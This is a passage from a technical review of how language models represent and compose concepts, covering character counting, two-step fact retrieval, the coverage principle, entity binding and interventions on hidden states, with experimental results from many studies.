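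Several heads contribute to this computation. One of them gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so it could not support the decision alone. The outputs of two others vary most at different distances, and the sum of all three separates all the values that matter. A probe would therefore find much finer resolution in the residual stream after all three heads than in the output of one. By the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary between "fits" and "does not fit" predicts line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

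Removing the dimensions that encode the count hurts Haiku's predictions mainly where a line break comes next, so the model uses them. Other work suggests that the curve also occurs in other models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the analysis on open models and found features that each respond most strongly around a particular position in the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer trained on line breaking, accurate line breaks appeared at the same time as the curve. Removing the count dimensions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

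### Does sharpening a representation improve the answers?

If poor resolution limits a model, improving the resolution should improve its answers. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Each question is a composite query because the answer depends on both the month and the number.

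The model represents numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a position, and circles with periods 2, 5 and 20 supply the rest of the information. In the original model, the points for each position are rather scattered. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned the model to move each number's average hidden state towards its ideal place on each circle, without ever training it on the answers.

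They numbered the months from 1 to 12 and added the number in the question, so June plus four gives 10. Training used only questions with sums up to 24, while the test included sums up to 96. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. Of the 1,074 questions, 210 fall within the training range. Even if the fine-tuned model got all 210 right, it must have answered at least 67% of the others correctly, compared with at most 38% for the original model. The improvement therefore extends beyond the training range, but many of the questions outside it contain larger numbers as well as new pairings, so this is not a clean test of held-out combinations.

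However, better resolution on the circles did not by itself produce the better answers. When Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened positions into the original model and left everything else unchanged, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The training must have changed something else that the answers depend on, perhaps how later layers use the numbers.

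The same approach also helped with line breaking. Training on an ideal curve for the character count reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced it more, to 4.6.

For composite concepts in text, the basic limit on reading a single hidden state follows mathematically, and the character count shows how large it can be in practice. The trade-off between resolution and generalisation has not been shown for these concepts. A direct test could borrow the design of the bird experiment and fine-tune several copies of a language model, each with a different balance between separating nearby values and keeping related values close. It would then measure how well each copy handles pairs of neighbouring values and held-out combinations. If the theory extends to composite concepts, the copies that separate neighbours best should do worse on the held-out combinations.

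## Checking two-step queries for the intermediate answer

To answer "the birth year of the author of 1984", a model can go from the novel to George Orwell and from Orwell to 1903. It may instead have learned to pair the novel directly with 1903, without representing Orwell at all. A model that represents Orwell as an intermediate step may also be able to answer new combinations, such as "the birthplace of the author of 1984", which the stored pairing would not help with.

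### Looking for Orwell with the logit lens

The search starts at the last token of "1984", the first position with access to the whole query. A researcher applies the logit lens after every layer, at that position and any later one before the answer. The lens returns only single tokens, so the researcher looks for "George" and scores each layer $\ell$ by that token's best rank in the vocabulary at any position $i$:

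$$s_\ell = \max_i \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_{i,\ell}(\text{George})}$$

The score is 1 if "George" ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. If the model works in two steps, the score for "George" should peak in the middle layers, before the start of "1903" ranks first.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) takes the maximum of this score over the layers as a sign that the intermediate answer is present. The paper sets no single threshold for a detection, but counts scores below 0.1 as very low and scores of 0.5 or more as high. A high score is unlikely to be pure chance, since with 28 layers, six positions and 128,000 vocabulary entries, random rankings would put a given token in the top two somewhere only about 0.3% of the time. But "George" is also the start of "George Eliot", and it may rank highly for any question about *1984* just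 because the model associates the novel with its author. A useful control would be to ask how many pages *1984* has and check whether "George" still ranks highly.

As with probes, a low score is only weak evidence that the intermediate answer is missing. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 on three-token queries, in which the first two tokens determine an intermediate token, and that token and the third determine the answer. The model learned the task, and its hidden states clustered by intermediate token. Yet the logit lens ranked that token no better than about 750th on average, out of some 50,000. When training also included the answers to the first step, the lens ranked it first from layer 3 onwards. The second model also used the same function for both steps, so the comparison isn't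 perfectly clean. In ordinary text, names like Orwell's often appear as the next token, so this problem is probably smaller in language models.

### Knowing both steps but not the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested 18 two-step tasks. Some combine two facts, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year, or a park's country and then the country's capital. Others involve translating a word's antonym, doing arithmetic, or manipulating strings and colours. Each prompt contains ten examples followed by a new query. In the book task, each example is a title followed by its author's birth year, and the query is a new title.

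Their main measure is the compositionality gap, which is the share of examples where a model gets the whole query wrong, out of those where it gets each step right separately. The table gives the gap for four tasks with 100 examples each.

| Models compared | Gap, first model | Gap, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1B and 405B parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1B and 32B parameters | 74% | 49% |
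| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models and could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before answering. Larger models have smaller gaps, but the benefit of size diminishes, and Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion.

Part of the gap comes from ambiguous prompts. In a list of titles and years, the years could be publication dates, so the model has to work out the relation as well as apply it. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction that named both steps, the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70B model came much closer to closing it.

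A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took two steps either. It could have learned to link the novel *1984* directly to Orwell's year of birth, since many web pages presumably mention both. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded queries whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one.

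Newer models can combine real facts with moderate success. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

### Through the intermediate answer or straight to the end

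Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on the 12 tasks where the model had answered enough queries correctly. When the model translated antonyms into Spanish, the English antonym almost always appeared before the translation. When it went from a film to its director's year of birth, a task very like the Orwell query, the director almost never appeared. Results were mixed when it added 100 to a number and doubled the sum. Across all tasks, 82% of examples had either a very low or a high score for the intermediate answer, which suggests that one mechanism goes through the intermediate answer and another goes directly to the final answer.

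The mechanism used was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$ across tasks). The intermediate answer also appeared in many queries that the model got wrong, so reaching it does not guarantee a correct final answer. Lu and colleagues found that the angle between the vectors of the two steps weakly predicts errors, but a model that answers directly may never combine those vectors.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also checked whether the decoded antonyms affect the answer. They took a hidden state from a run that translated one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. The score of the original answer fell by 0.95, and the score of the Spanish word for the inserted antonym rose by 0.20. The model could evidently use the inserted antonym to some extent, but the insertion mainly suppressed the original answer. The effects were smaller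 for products and companies.

To explain why a model uses one mechanism or the other, they tested whether a single shift could take every question in a task to its answer:

$$u_{\text{answer}} \approx e_{\text{question}} + t$$

Here $e_{\text{question}}$ is the average input embedding of the book or film title, $u_{\text{answer}}$ is the unembedding vector of the answer's first token, and $t$ is shared by all examples in a task. They fitted $t$ on 100 examples and measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors for the rest. The better a task fitted this pattern, the weaker the signal of the intermediate answer ($r^2 = 0.65$; the average over five models was 0.66). When they decoded the hidden states with a version of Patchscopes instead, $r^2$ was only 0.30.

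They suggest that training turns some two-step functions into single units, which the model then applies directly. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on 12 tasks, three of which translate antonyms. A high cosine similarity may also reflect the answers alone. Most birth years start with similar tokens, so a shift towards "some year in the twentieth century" could fit every film without matching any film to the right year. Shuffling the answers within each task would show how much of the fit depends on pairing each query with its correct answer.

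### Inferring an unstated country from examples

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence of an intermediate answer because its main test does not depend on the vocabulary. It studies prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the right continuation is Ottawa. Neither a country nor the word "capital" appears in the prompt. Gemma-2-27B reaches high accuracy with 20 examples.

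The researchers ran this kind of prompt alongside one that asks for telephone codes, such as "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa,". They copied the output of two attention heads in layer 24 from the telephone prompt into a prompt about capitals that ended in "Florence,". If those heads represent the country, the model should answer "Ottawa", which is not the right answer to either prompt. In one experiment, the capital of the copied country rose from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands to the top ten in at least 73% of cases, and to first place in over 40%. The two heads therefore seem to represent the country separately from what the prompt asks about it. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, distinguish capitals from telephone codes.

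With only two examples, copying the same heads' outputs had little effect, although those outputs already clustered somewhat by country. The model can apparently represent the country before it has inferred that the task requires it. The smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism.

The study also trained two-layer transformers on numerical concepts. In one task, the model had to infer from examples such as "5, 9. 3, 7." that it should add 4. The average vectors for different amounts lay almost exactly on a line, and moving along that line changed the amount the model added. For circles of different radii, the vectors formed a smooth curve instead.

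### Facts that training never combined

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so the researchers knew which facts the training examples combined. The models learned to combine facts only long after they had memorised the training examples, a delayed form of generalisation called grokking. Even then, the ability did not extend to facts that had never appeared in a combination during training.

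Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment to find out why. They invented 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities and set 2,000 facts aside. The model was trained on each fact individually, but its 273,600 two-step training queries used only the other 38,000. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary eight-layer transformer and a modified one on new queries.

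| First fact used in training queries | Second fact used in training queries | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | Partial, and later still | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

Whether the model can answer a two-step query depends on the second fact, apparently because of where the model stores it. Suppose training includes "Orwell, birth year, 1903" only as a separate fact, never as the second step of a query. The lower layers learn to look up the year from the token "Orwell", and the upper layers only have to output it. In the two-step query, the model identifies Orwell at around layer 5, above the layers that can look up the year. The upper layers can look it up only if they also store the fact, and training makes them store only the facts it uses as second steps.

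Two interventions support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens, and accuracy on the failing queries rose substantially. The looped transformer in the table runs the same four layers twice, so the second pass can use whatever the first has stored. In that model, the intermediate entity's vectors at layers 1 and 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about 0 in the ordinary model. Looping also helped on sentences based on real facts, with 62% to 79% accuracy on queries whose second fact had never been combined with another in training.

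Large language models have many more layers, and their training text uses common facts in many ways, so they may store these facts at several depths. They have not seen invented facts from fine-tuning used in such varied ways, which would be consistent with their failure to combine two of them.

### The coverage principle

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how far a model can generalise if it never sees the intermediate answer and only learns which parts of a query are interchangeable. Suppose the training data contain three queries:

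- 1984, author, birth year: 1903
- Animal Farm, author, birth year: 1903
- 1984, author, birthplace: Motihari

The model can then answer a fourth query, about the birthplace of the author of *Animal Farm*, in three steps:

1. The two queries about birth years differ only in the title and have the same answer. This is evidence that "1984, author" and "Animal Farm, author" are interchangeable, or functionally equivalent.
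2. No other pair of training queries contradicts this.
3. Replacing "1984, author" with "Animal Farm, author" in the query about birthplace therefore leaves the answer unchanged, at Motihari.

Agreement on one shared question is weak evidence, though. Evelyn Waugh was also born in 1903, so "Brideshead Revisited, author" would pass the same test. Chang and colleagues therefore require agreement on at least $k$ shared questions. The $k$-coverage of a dataset is the set of all queries that a chain of such replacements can reach from a training query. According to the coverage principle, if a model can generalise only through such replacements, the training data do not determine its answers outside this set.

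This is true of such a model almost by definition. The experiments test how well it describes real transformers. Chang and colleagues filled in both steps at random, so that the model had no other regularity to use. With 50 tokens and 10,000 training queries, accuracy on queries outside the coverage stayed at chance (2%) however long they trained the model. Inside the coverage, when there was more evidence for the replacement, the model learned queries sooner and hidden states with the same intermediate token clustered more tightly.

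To cover every combination of familiar steps, the number of training queries $N$ must grow with the number of tokens $n$ roughly as

$$N \sim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The exponent is 2 for $k=1$, 2.25 for $k=2$ and approaches 2.5 for large $k$, so the data requirement grows at least quadratically. The 2025 paper derived this requirement as a minimum, and the 2026 version proves that this much data is also sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as many queries. Models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters had exponents of 2.13 and 2.28, so making the model 20 times larger did not slow the growth.

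But the number of possible queries grows even faster, as $n^3$, so the share that training must cover falls. With 50 tokens, about 20,000 of the 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps (roughly a third) were enough. Doubling the number of tokens would reduce that share by about 40% each time.

This limit may not apply to language models, since they also learn single facts, many of which can serve as either step. Chang and colleagues list two other ways a model can generalise: by using a general property of a function, such as that the order of its inputs doesn't matter, or by using the same function for both steps. The looped transformer generalises in the second way.

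### When one part of the query matters twice

Replacement works less well if part of the query affects the answer in two ways, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. In "the age of the author of *1984* when it was published", the title determines both the author and the publication date. Orwell was 45 when *1984* came out and 42 when *Animal Farm* did, so swapping the titles changes the answer. Training on such questions therefore does not push the model to merge "Orwell, reached from *1984*" and "Orwell, reached from *Animal Farm*" into one representation.

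In this test, the second token helped determine the intermediate token and also affected the final answer directly. The model failed to generalise fully even with 50,000 of about 61,000 combinations in training, and using a model with 1.5 billion parameters made little difference. After 36,000 passes through the data, accuracy reached 96%, but the model still had no unified representation of the intermediate token. Hidden states with the same intermediate token had a cosine similarity only 0.01 higher than others, unless they also shared the second token, in which case the difference was 0.18.

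A model may therefore answer held-out combinations accurately even if no single probe can detect the intermediate answer across all queries. For example, a probe for Orwell trained on questions about *1984* might fail on questions about *Animal Farm*, even if the model answers both correctly.

### New combinations that give familiar results

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, question whether held-out combinations are always new. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions, such as sorting a string's letters or finding its most frequent letter, and tested them on new sequences. But sorting a string and then finding its most frequent letter gives the same result as the reverse order, which they call composition equivalence. A model trained on one order can therefore get the other right without combining anything.

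With random one-to-one functions that had no such equivalences, models trained only on final outputs scored 0% on new sequences, even for just two functions. With the string functions, the result depended on how different a test sequence had to be from every training sequence.

| Largest permitted match with any training sequence | Accuracy on test sequences |
|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% |
| 25% | 8% |
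| 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 95% | 84% |

Accuracy is lower than the permitted match in every row but the first, so a model could have got those scores by imitating the training sequence that behaves most like the new one.

The other factor is module coverage, which measures whether each function appears in the same positions, and next to the same functions, in training and in the test. For positions, the measure is

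$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big)$$

where $k$ is now the length of the sequence, $T_j$ is the function in position $j$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two distributions differ. Accuracy fell steadily as this difference grew. The facts that Zhang and colleagues' model never saw as second steps are an extreme case.

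These results matter more for how to build a test than for explaining why models fail. Chang and colleagues studied new inputs to one fixed pair of functions, whereas Pruthi and colleagues studied new sequences of functions. In both studies, models trained only on final answers succeeded where the training data contained something equivalent to the test case. Holding out "father's wife" is therefore a poor test of two-step queries if training includes "mother", because the answers are usually the same.

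Some evidence points to the same effect in a pretrained model. Llama 3 8B became much better at predicting the output of programs when fine-tuning included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly better when it did not. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the programs' structure, so the programs' equivalence may not be the only cause.

### What writing out the steps changes

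If the model writes "George Orwell" before it gives the year, the name becomes part of the input to the next prediction. The lower layers can then use the name to look up a birth year that they have stored only as a single fact. If Zhang and colleagues' explanation is right, this removes the main obstacle. The fine-tuned models that could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps did well when they wrote them out.

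Writing out the steps also reduces the training data needed. When Chang and colleagues trained models to output each intermediate token, the exponent for three-step queries fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and two-, three- and five-step queries had similar exponents. Each query had in effect become a series of single steps. Path ambiguity became less harmful but remained a problem, and the representation of the intermediate token still depended partly on the token that was used twice.

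In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, models that wrote out each step were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, including sequences made of random functions. They did much worse on some longer or shorter sequences, mainly because the functions appeared in unfamiliar positions.

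## Testing whether the model uses the composite representation

Finding a representation of George Orwell in a hidden state does not show that the model uses it to get to 1903. To test this, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. Much of this work studies how a model represents which attribute belongs to which object, a simpler problem than the two-step query.

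### Three interventions

Suppose a model reads "The square is red and the circle is blue", and a probe has found a direction $v$ of length 1 for red in the hidden state at "red". The weakest test removes that direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the model uses the direction, removing it should make the model worse at questions about the square's colour but not at unrelated questions. Any damage to a hidden state can cause errors, so the test also needs a control that subtracts a random vector as long as the part that was removed. Just removing a random direction would change the hidden state too little, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically accounts for about 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length.

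A stronger test is to swap hidden states between two inputs, as in the activation patching of split words. For example, a researcher could copy the state at "green" from a sentence about a green square over the state at "red". If the model now answers "green", the copied state contains the colour that the model uses, since random damage would rarely produce that answer. As a control, the researcher can shift the original state by a random vector of the same length as the difference between the two states. But a swap replaces the whole hidden state, so it does not show which part mattered.

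Adding a vector isolates that part:

$$h' = h + (\bar h_{\text{green}} - \bar h_{\text{red}})$$

The bars denote averages over many sentences, which cancel most of what is unrelated to colour. If adding this vector changes the answer to "green", and adding a random vector of equal length leaves it at "red", this one vector is enough to change the colour. However, a large addition could create a hidden state that never occurs in normal use, so the model may respond to it abnormally.

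### Which colour goes with which shape

A sum of parts cannot represent which properties belong to which object. Adding the vectors for red, square, blue and circle gives the same total for "red square, blue circle" as for "blue square, red circle". A transformer has a separate hidden state at each token, so it doesn't have to add everything together, but it still has to link "square" with "red", which is called binding.

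In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied passages in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model gives each pair a label, called a binding ID, and adds it to the hidden states of both members. The hidden state at "France" would then be a vector for France plus a vector for "pair 1".

They first replaced the hidden states of Alice's country with those of a country from another passage. LLaMA-30B then placed Alice in the new country's capital and left Bob where he was, as the proposal predicts. Next, they estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the first country's hidden states and subtracting it from the second's should exchange the labels without changing the countries. The table shows the share of questions that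 the model answered in line with the original passage.

| Labels exchanged | Question about Alice | Question about Bob | Same test with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% | 98%, 100% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% | 98%, 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97%, 100% |

A score near zero is unusually clear evidence because it means the model consistently gave the other person's city. With two possible answers, a damaged model would be right about half the time. Exchanging both sets of labels restores the original pairing, and accuracy recovers.

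The labels also seem to be largely independent of the content. In a version with three pairs, where chance is 33%, labels estimated from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Labels from a task about coloured shapes still gave 71%, and random vectors gave 31%. Such a label can link any name to any country, including pairings absent from the training data. When two labels were too close together, LLaMA-13B confused the pairs, much as models can confuse nearby values of one concept. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism only in large enough models, and models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

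### What the labels contain

The labels partly encode order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a subspace that encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and showed that changing it changes the binding. Yet Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that altering the tokens' position signals had little effect. The two results are compatible if the model records the order when it reads each pair and later uses that record.

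Order becomes unreliable in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) separates three explanations by copying the final token's hidden state from one run into another. In the run that receives the copy, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the run that supplies it, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, and the question is about Ann, who comes second. If the copied state encodes "second place", the model should answer jam. If it encodes "Ann", the model should answer ale, and if it points directly to the answer, the model should answer pie.

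All nine models tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of the three signals. With 20 groups of items, position in the list decided the answer at the beginning and end, but it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers in the middle, which depended mainly on the other two signals. Experiments with two or three pairs would have missed this difference. A formula combining all three signals matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, while position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 of a uniform guess.

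A text can also state several facts about each person, such as where Sean was born and where he lives now. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B label each city by both person and relation. In a small subspace of the middle layers, these labels form a grid, with person along one direction and relation along the other. Moving a hidden state one step along the relation direction lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer for the next relation. Changes in a random subspace had little or no effect on accuracy. Adding the two labels works here because each city has its own hidden state, so one sum never has to represent two people.

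Facts may also change partway through a text. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced how Gemma and Llama models update bindings to a small set of attention heads. An attention head matches positions by comparing a "query" vector at one with a "key" vector at another. The binding signal was clear in both queries and keys in Gemma but mainly in keys in Llama, so an intervention designed for one family may fail in the other.

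Whether a model learns such labels seems to depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. They subtracted the average vector for one role, added the average for the other, and counted how often the model switched to the opposite rule's answer. With 100 tokens and two rules, the models handled new examples well but switched only 5% of the time, compared with 95% when there were ten rules. The two-rule models must have solved new examples in some other way, so good generalisation does not by itself show that a model uses an abstract role. Changing the architecture mattered much less, and even networks without attention learned the roles when the data were varied enough.

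### Binding in a single vector

Embedding models such as CLIP have a harder problem, because they compress a whole scene into one vector. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that the vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of one vector per object. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the result closely matched the vector for the scene with that swap made. For CLIP on images of simple 3D shapes, the nearest scene vector was the correct one essentially every time.

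They also removed parts of the scene vectors and measured how well probes could still read the attributes (such as colours) and the whole objects. As a control, they subtracted object vectors with shuffled identities. The table gives probe accuracy on image vectors.

| Removed | CLIP, attributes | CLIP, objects | Untrained, attributes | Untrained, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
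| Attribute vectors | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Object vectors | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled object vectors | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

CLIP's vectors therefore contain something about each object beyond a list of attributes. But the untrained network shows the same pattern. Subtracting an object's average vector probably removes most of what a linear probe can use in any network, so this result is weak evidence about what CLIP has learned. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information that a probe can extract.

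In the more informative test, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict scene vectors from the attributes, then tested them on scenes where every object was a new combination of attributes. The predictions usually contained the right attributes, but for CLIP's image vectors they matched the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have a separate, irregular vector for each combination, which may be why it often fails to match an image to the caption that pairs colours and shapes correctly.

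Models trained from scratch on artificial scenes did learn a regular rule. With 400 possible objects, they needed to see about half of them in training, and with 2,500 or more, about 30%. Their vectors fitted a formula with a product term:

$$u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{red}} \circ v_{\text{square}}$$

A product helps because it distinguishes scenes that pair the same colors and shapes differently. Let $v$ be +1 for red and for square, and −1 for blue and for circle. Multiplying color by shape for each object gives +1 and +1 for "red square, blue circle", which add up to 2, and −1 and −1 for "blue square, red circle", which add up to −2. The theorem that perfect transfer requires a sum of parts was proved for vectors that each represent one combination, so it does not carry over to scenes with several objects.

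### Removing grammar from a network that generalises

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used removal to study how a network handles new sentence structures. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or logical forms. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, while in the test sentences such phrases modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects.

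The networks scored almost 100% on familiar structures but much lower on the new ones. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork that generalises better by learning which weights to switch off while leaving the rest unchanged.

| Task | New structure | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical forms | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
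| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical forms | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

They take this as evidence that part of the trained network already implements a solution. That is plausible, but the search used examples of the new structures, so the choice of weights may have supplied some of the solution. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the solution comes from the search.

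To see what the subnetwork relies on, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from every layer with LEACE, a method that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept better than a constant guess would. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases reduced accuracy on indirect objects to almost zero. Erasing only the grouping of phrases that modify indirect objects reduced accuracy much less. Kumon and Yanaka argue that a compositional solution would need exactly this narrower information, so the subnetwork must also have a non-compositional solution. The subnetwork might instead apply one general rule to every modified noun, and part of that rule might survive the narrower erasure.

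In the test on subjects, erasing the information about modified direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially for logical forms. The subnetwork had apparently tied modified phrases too closely to direct objects. General damage to the model is hard to reconcile with this improvement. As a control, the researchers checked whether a probe could still translate individual words from the encoder's states, which does not require grammar. Removing phrase structure lowered the probe's accuracy only from 87.9% to 83.8% in the subnetwork for indirect objects.

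### Routing tokens by position

In *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026), the researchers traced generalisation through a small transformer almost step by step. Each puzzle defines its own code. For example, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The network must then work out "A S B". It got 94% of new puzzles right, and the circuit has three stages:

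1. Some attention heads link each colour in the worked example to the position of its letter. Pink belongs to D, the third symbol, and blue to B, the first, so the pattern is third, first, third.
2. Other heads do the same for the question, where red is now first and blue is third.
3. The final heads follow the pattern and output the colour at each position, which gives "blue red blue".

Tang and colleagues tested this account by swapping the position information of the two letters in the question. As predicted, the main output head shifted its attention to the wrong colour, and accuracy fell to 76%. Randomly shuffling the position information had no such systematic effect. Accuracy did not fall further because other heads perform a similar function, and removing any single head made little difference. So when removing one component has no effect, the reason may only be that other components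 can perform the same function.

Linear probes could not identify the function S from any hidden state. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network applies functions without encoding what they mean. More precisely, it seems to store the function as positions spread over the tokens of the example, not as a single vector. The network's method is also inflexible, since moving the function symbol to the front, as in "S A B", reduced accuracy to chance.

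### Recombining without composing

Lake and Baroni presented networks trained on puzzles of this kind as evidence that a standard network can be systematic. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. Their replication scored 95.2% on the usual test, but only one of the test's 200 sets of rules contained a form of rule absent from training.

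Accuracy was almost as high on new pairings of familiar rule parts (95%) as on familiar pairings (96%). It fell to 13–45% when a rule had an unfamiliar form, such as three arguments instead of two, even though the puzzles included just as many demonstrations of the rule.

The most striking failure involved two familiar rules: f, which reverses its arguments, and g, which keeps their order. The transformer got every query wrong when it had to apply f, then g, then f. When it was given the inner expression and the outer step as separate questions, it answered both correctly 98.8% of the time. Most of its wrong answers to the full queries matched the result of applying f three times.

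Willkomm and colleagues conclude that these networks substitute new symbols into familiar structures without learning the rules. Their evidence is strong for three-step queries. But for one order of the rules, the transformer correctly answered 84–87% of two-step queries whose form did not appear in the examples, which looks like at least limited composition. The study tested only answers, not hidden states. The circuit described by Tang and colleagues may explain the failures, because it routes tokens that are in the prompt, and the result of an inner function does not appear there. Neither study tested this explanation.

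### Do the effects of several changes add up?

Most interventions change one thing at a time, but a composite concept may involve several directions, so it matters whether their separate effects predict their joint effect. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this with sparse autoencoder latents. They took the 16 most active latents at one token, removed random subsets of them from the hidden state, and measured a score for the model's behaviour. They then fitted a formula that gives each latent a fixed effect and measured the share of the variation in the score that the formula left unexplained.

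Suppose the score is 10 with two latents in place, 8 without the first and 7 without the second. If the effects add up, removing both should give 5. If removing both gives 7 instead, the best additive formula leaves one sixth of the variation in the four scores unexplained.

The combination grid has 65,536 cells, one for each subset of the sixteen latents. Fitting used 256 of these cells, and testing used 128 others. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the additive formula ranked the held-out subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised the average to 0.996.

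As a stricter control than random directions of equal size, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions within the space they span, keeping their total the same. The additive formula predicted joint effects less accurately with the rotated contributions in all 18 cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left 2% of the variation unexplained with the original latents and 12% with the rotated ones. The latents are therefore better units for predicting joint effects than arbitrary directions in the same space.

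Adding vectors gave a much less regular result. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and tested 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The additive formula left 64% of the variation unexplained and had a rank correlation of 0.59. Including pair terms raised the correlation to 0.78 but still left 39% unexplained. The two experiments differ in task as well as method, so the difference between adding and removing may not explain the contrast. Still, tests of each vector alone may not predict the effect of adding several to change a composite concept, so the combination itself needs testing.
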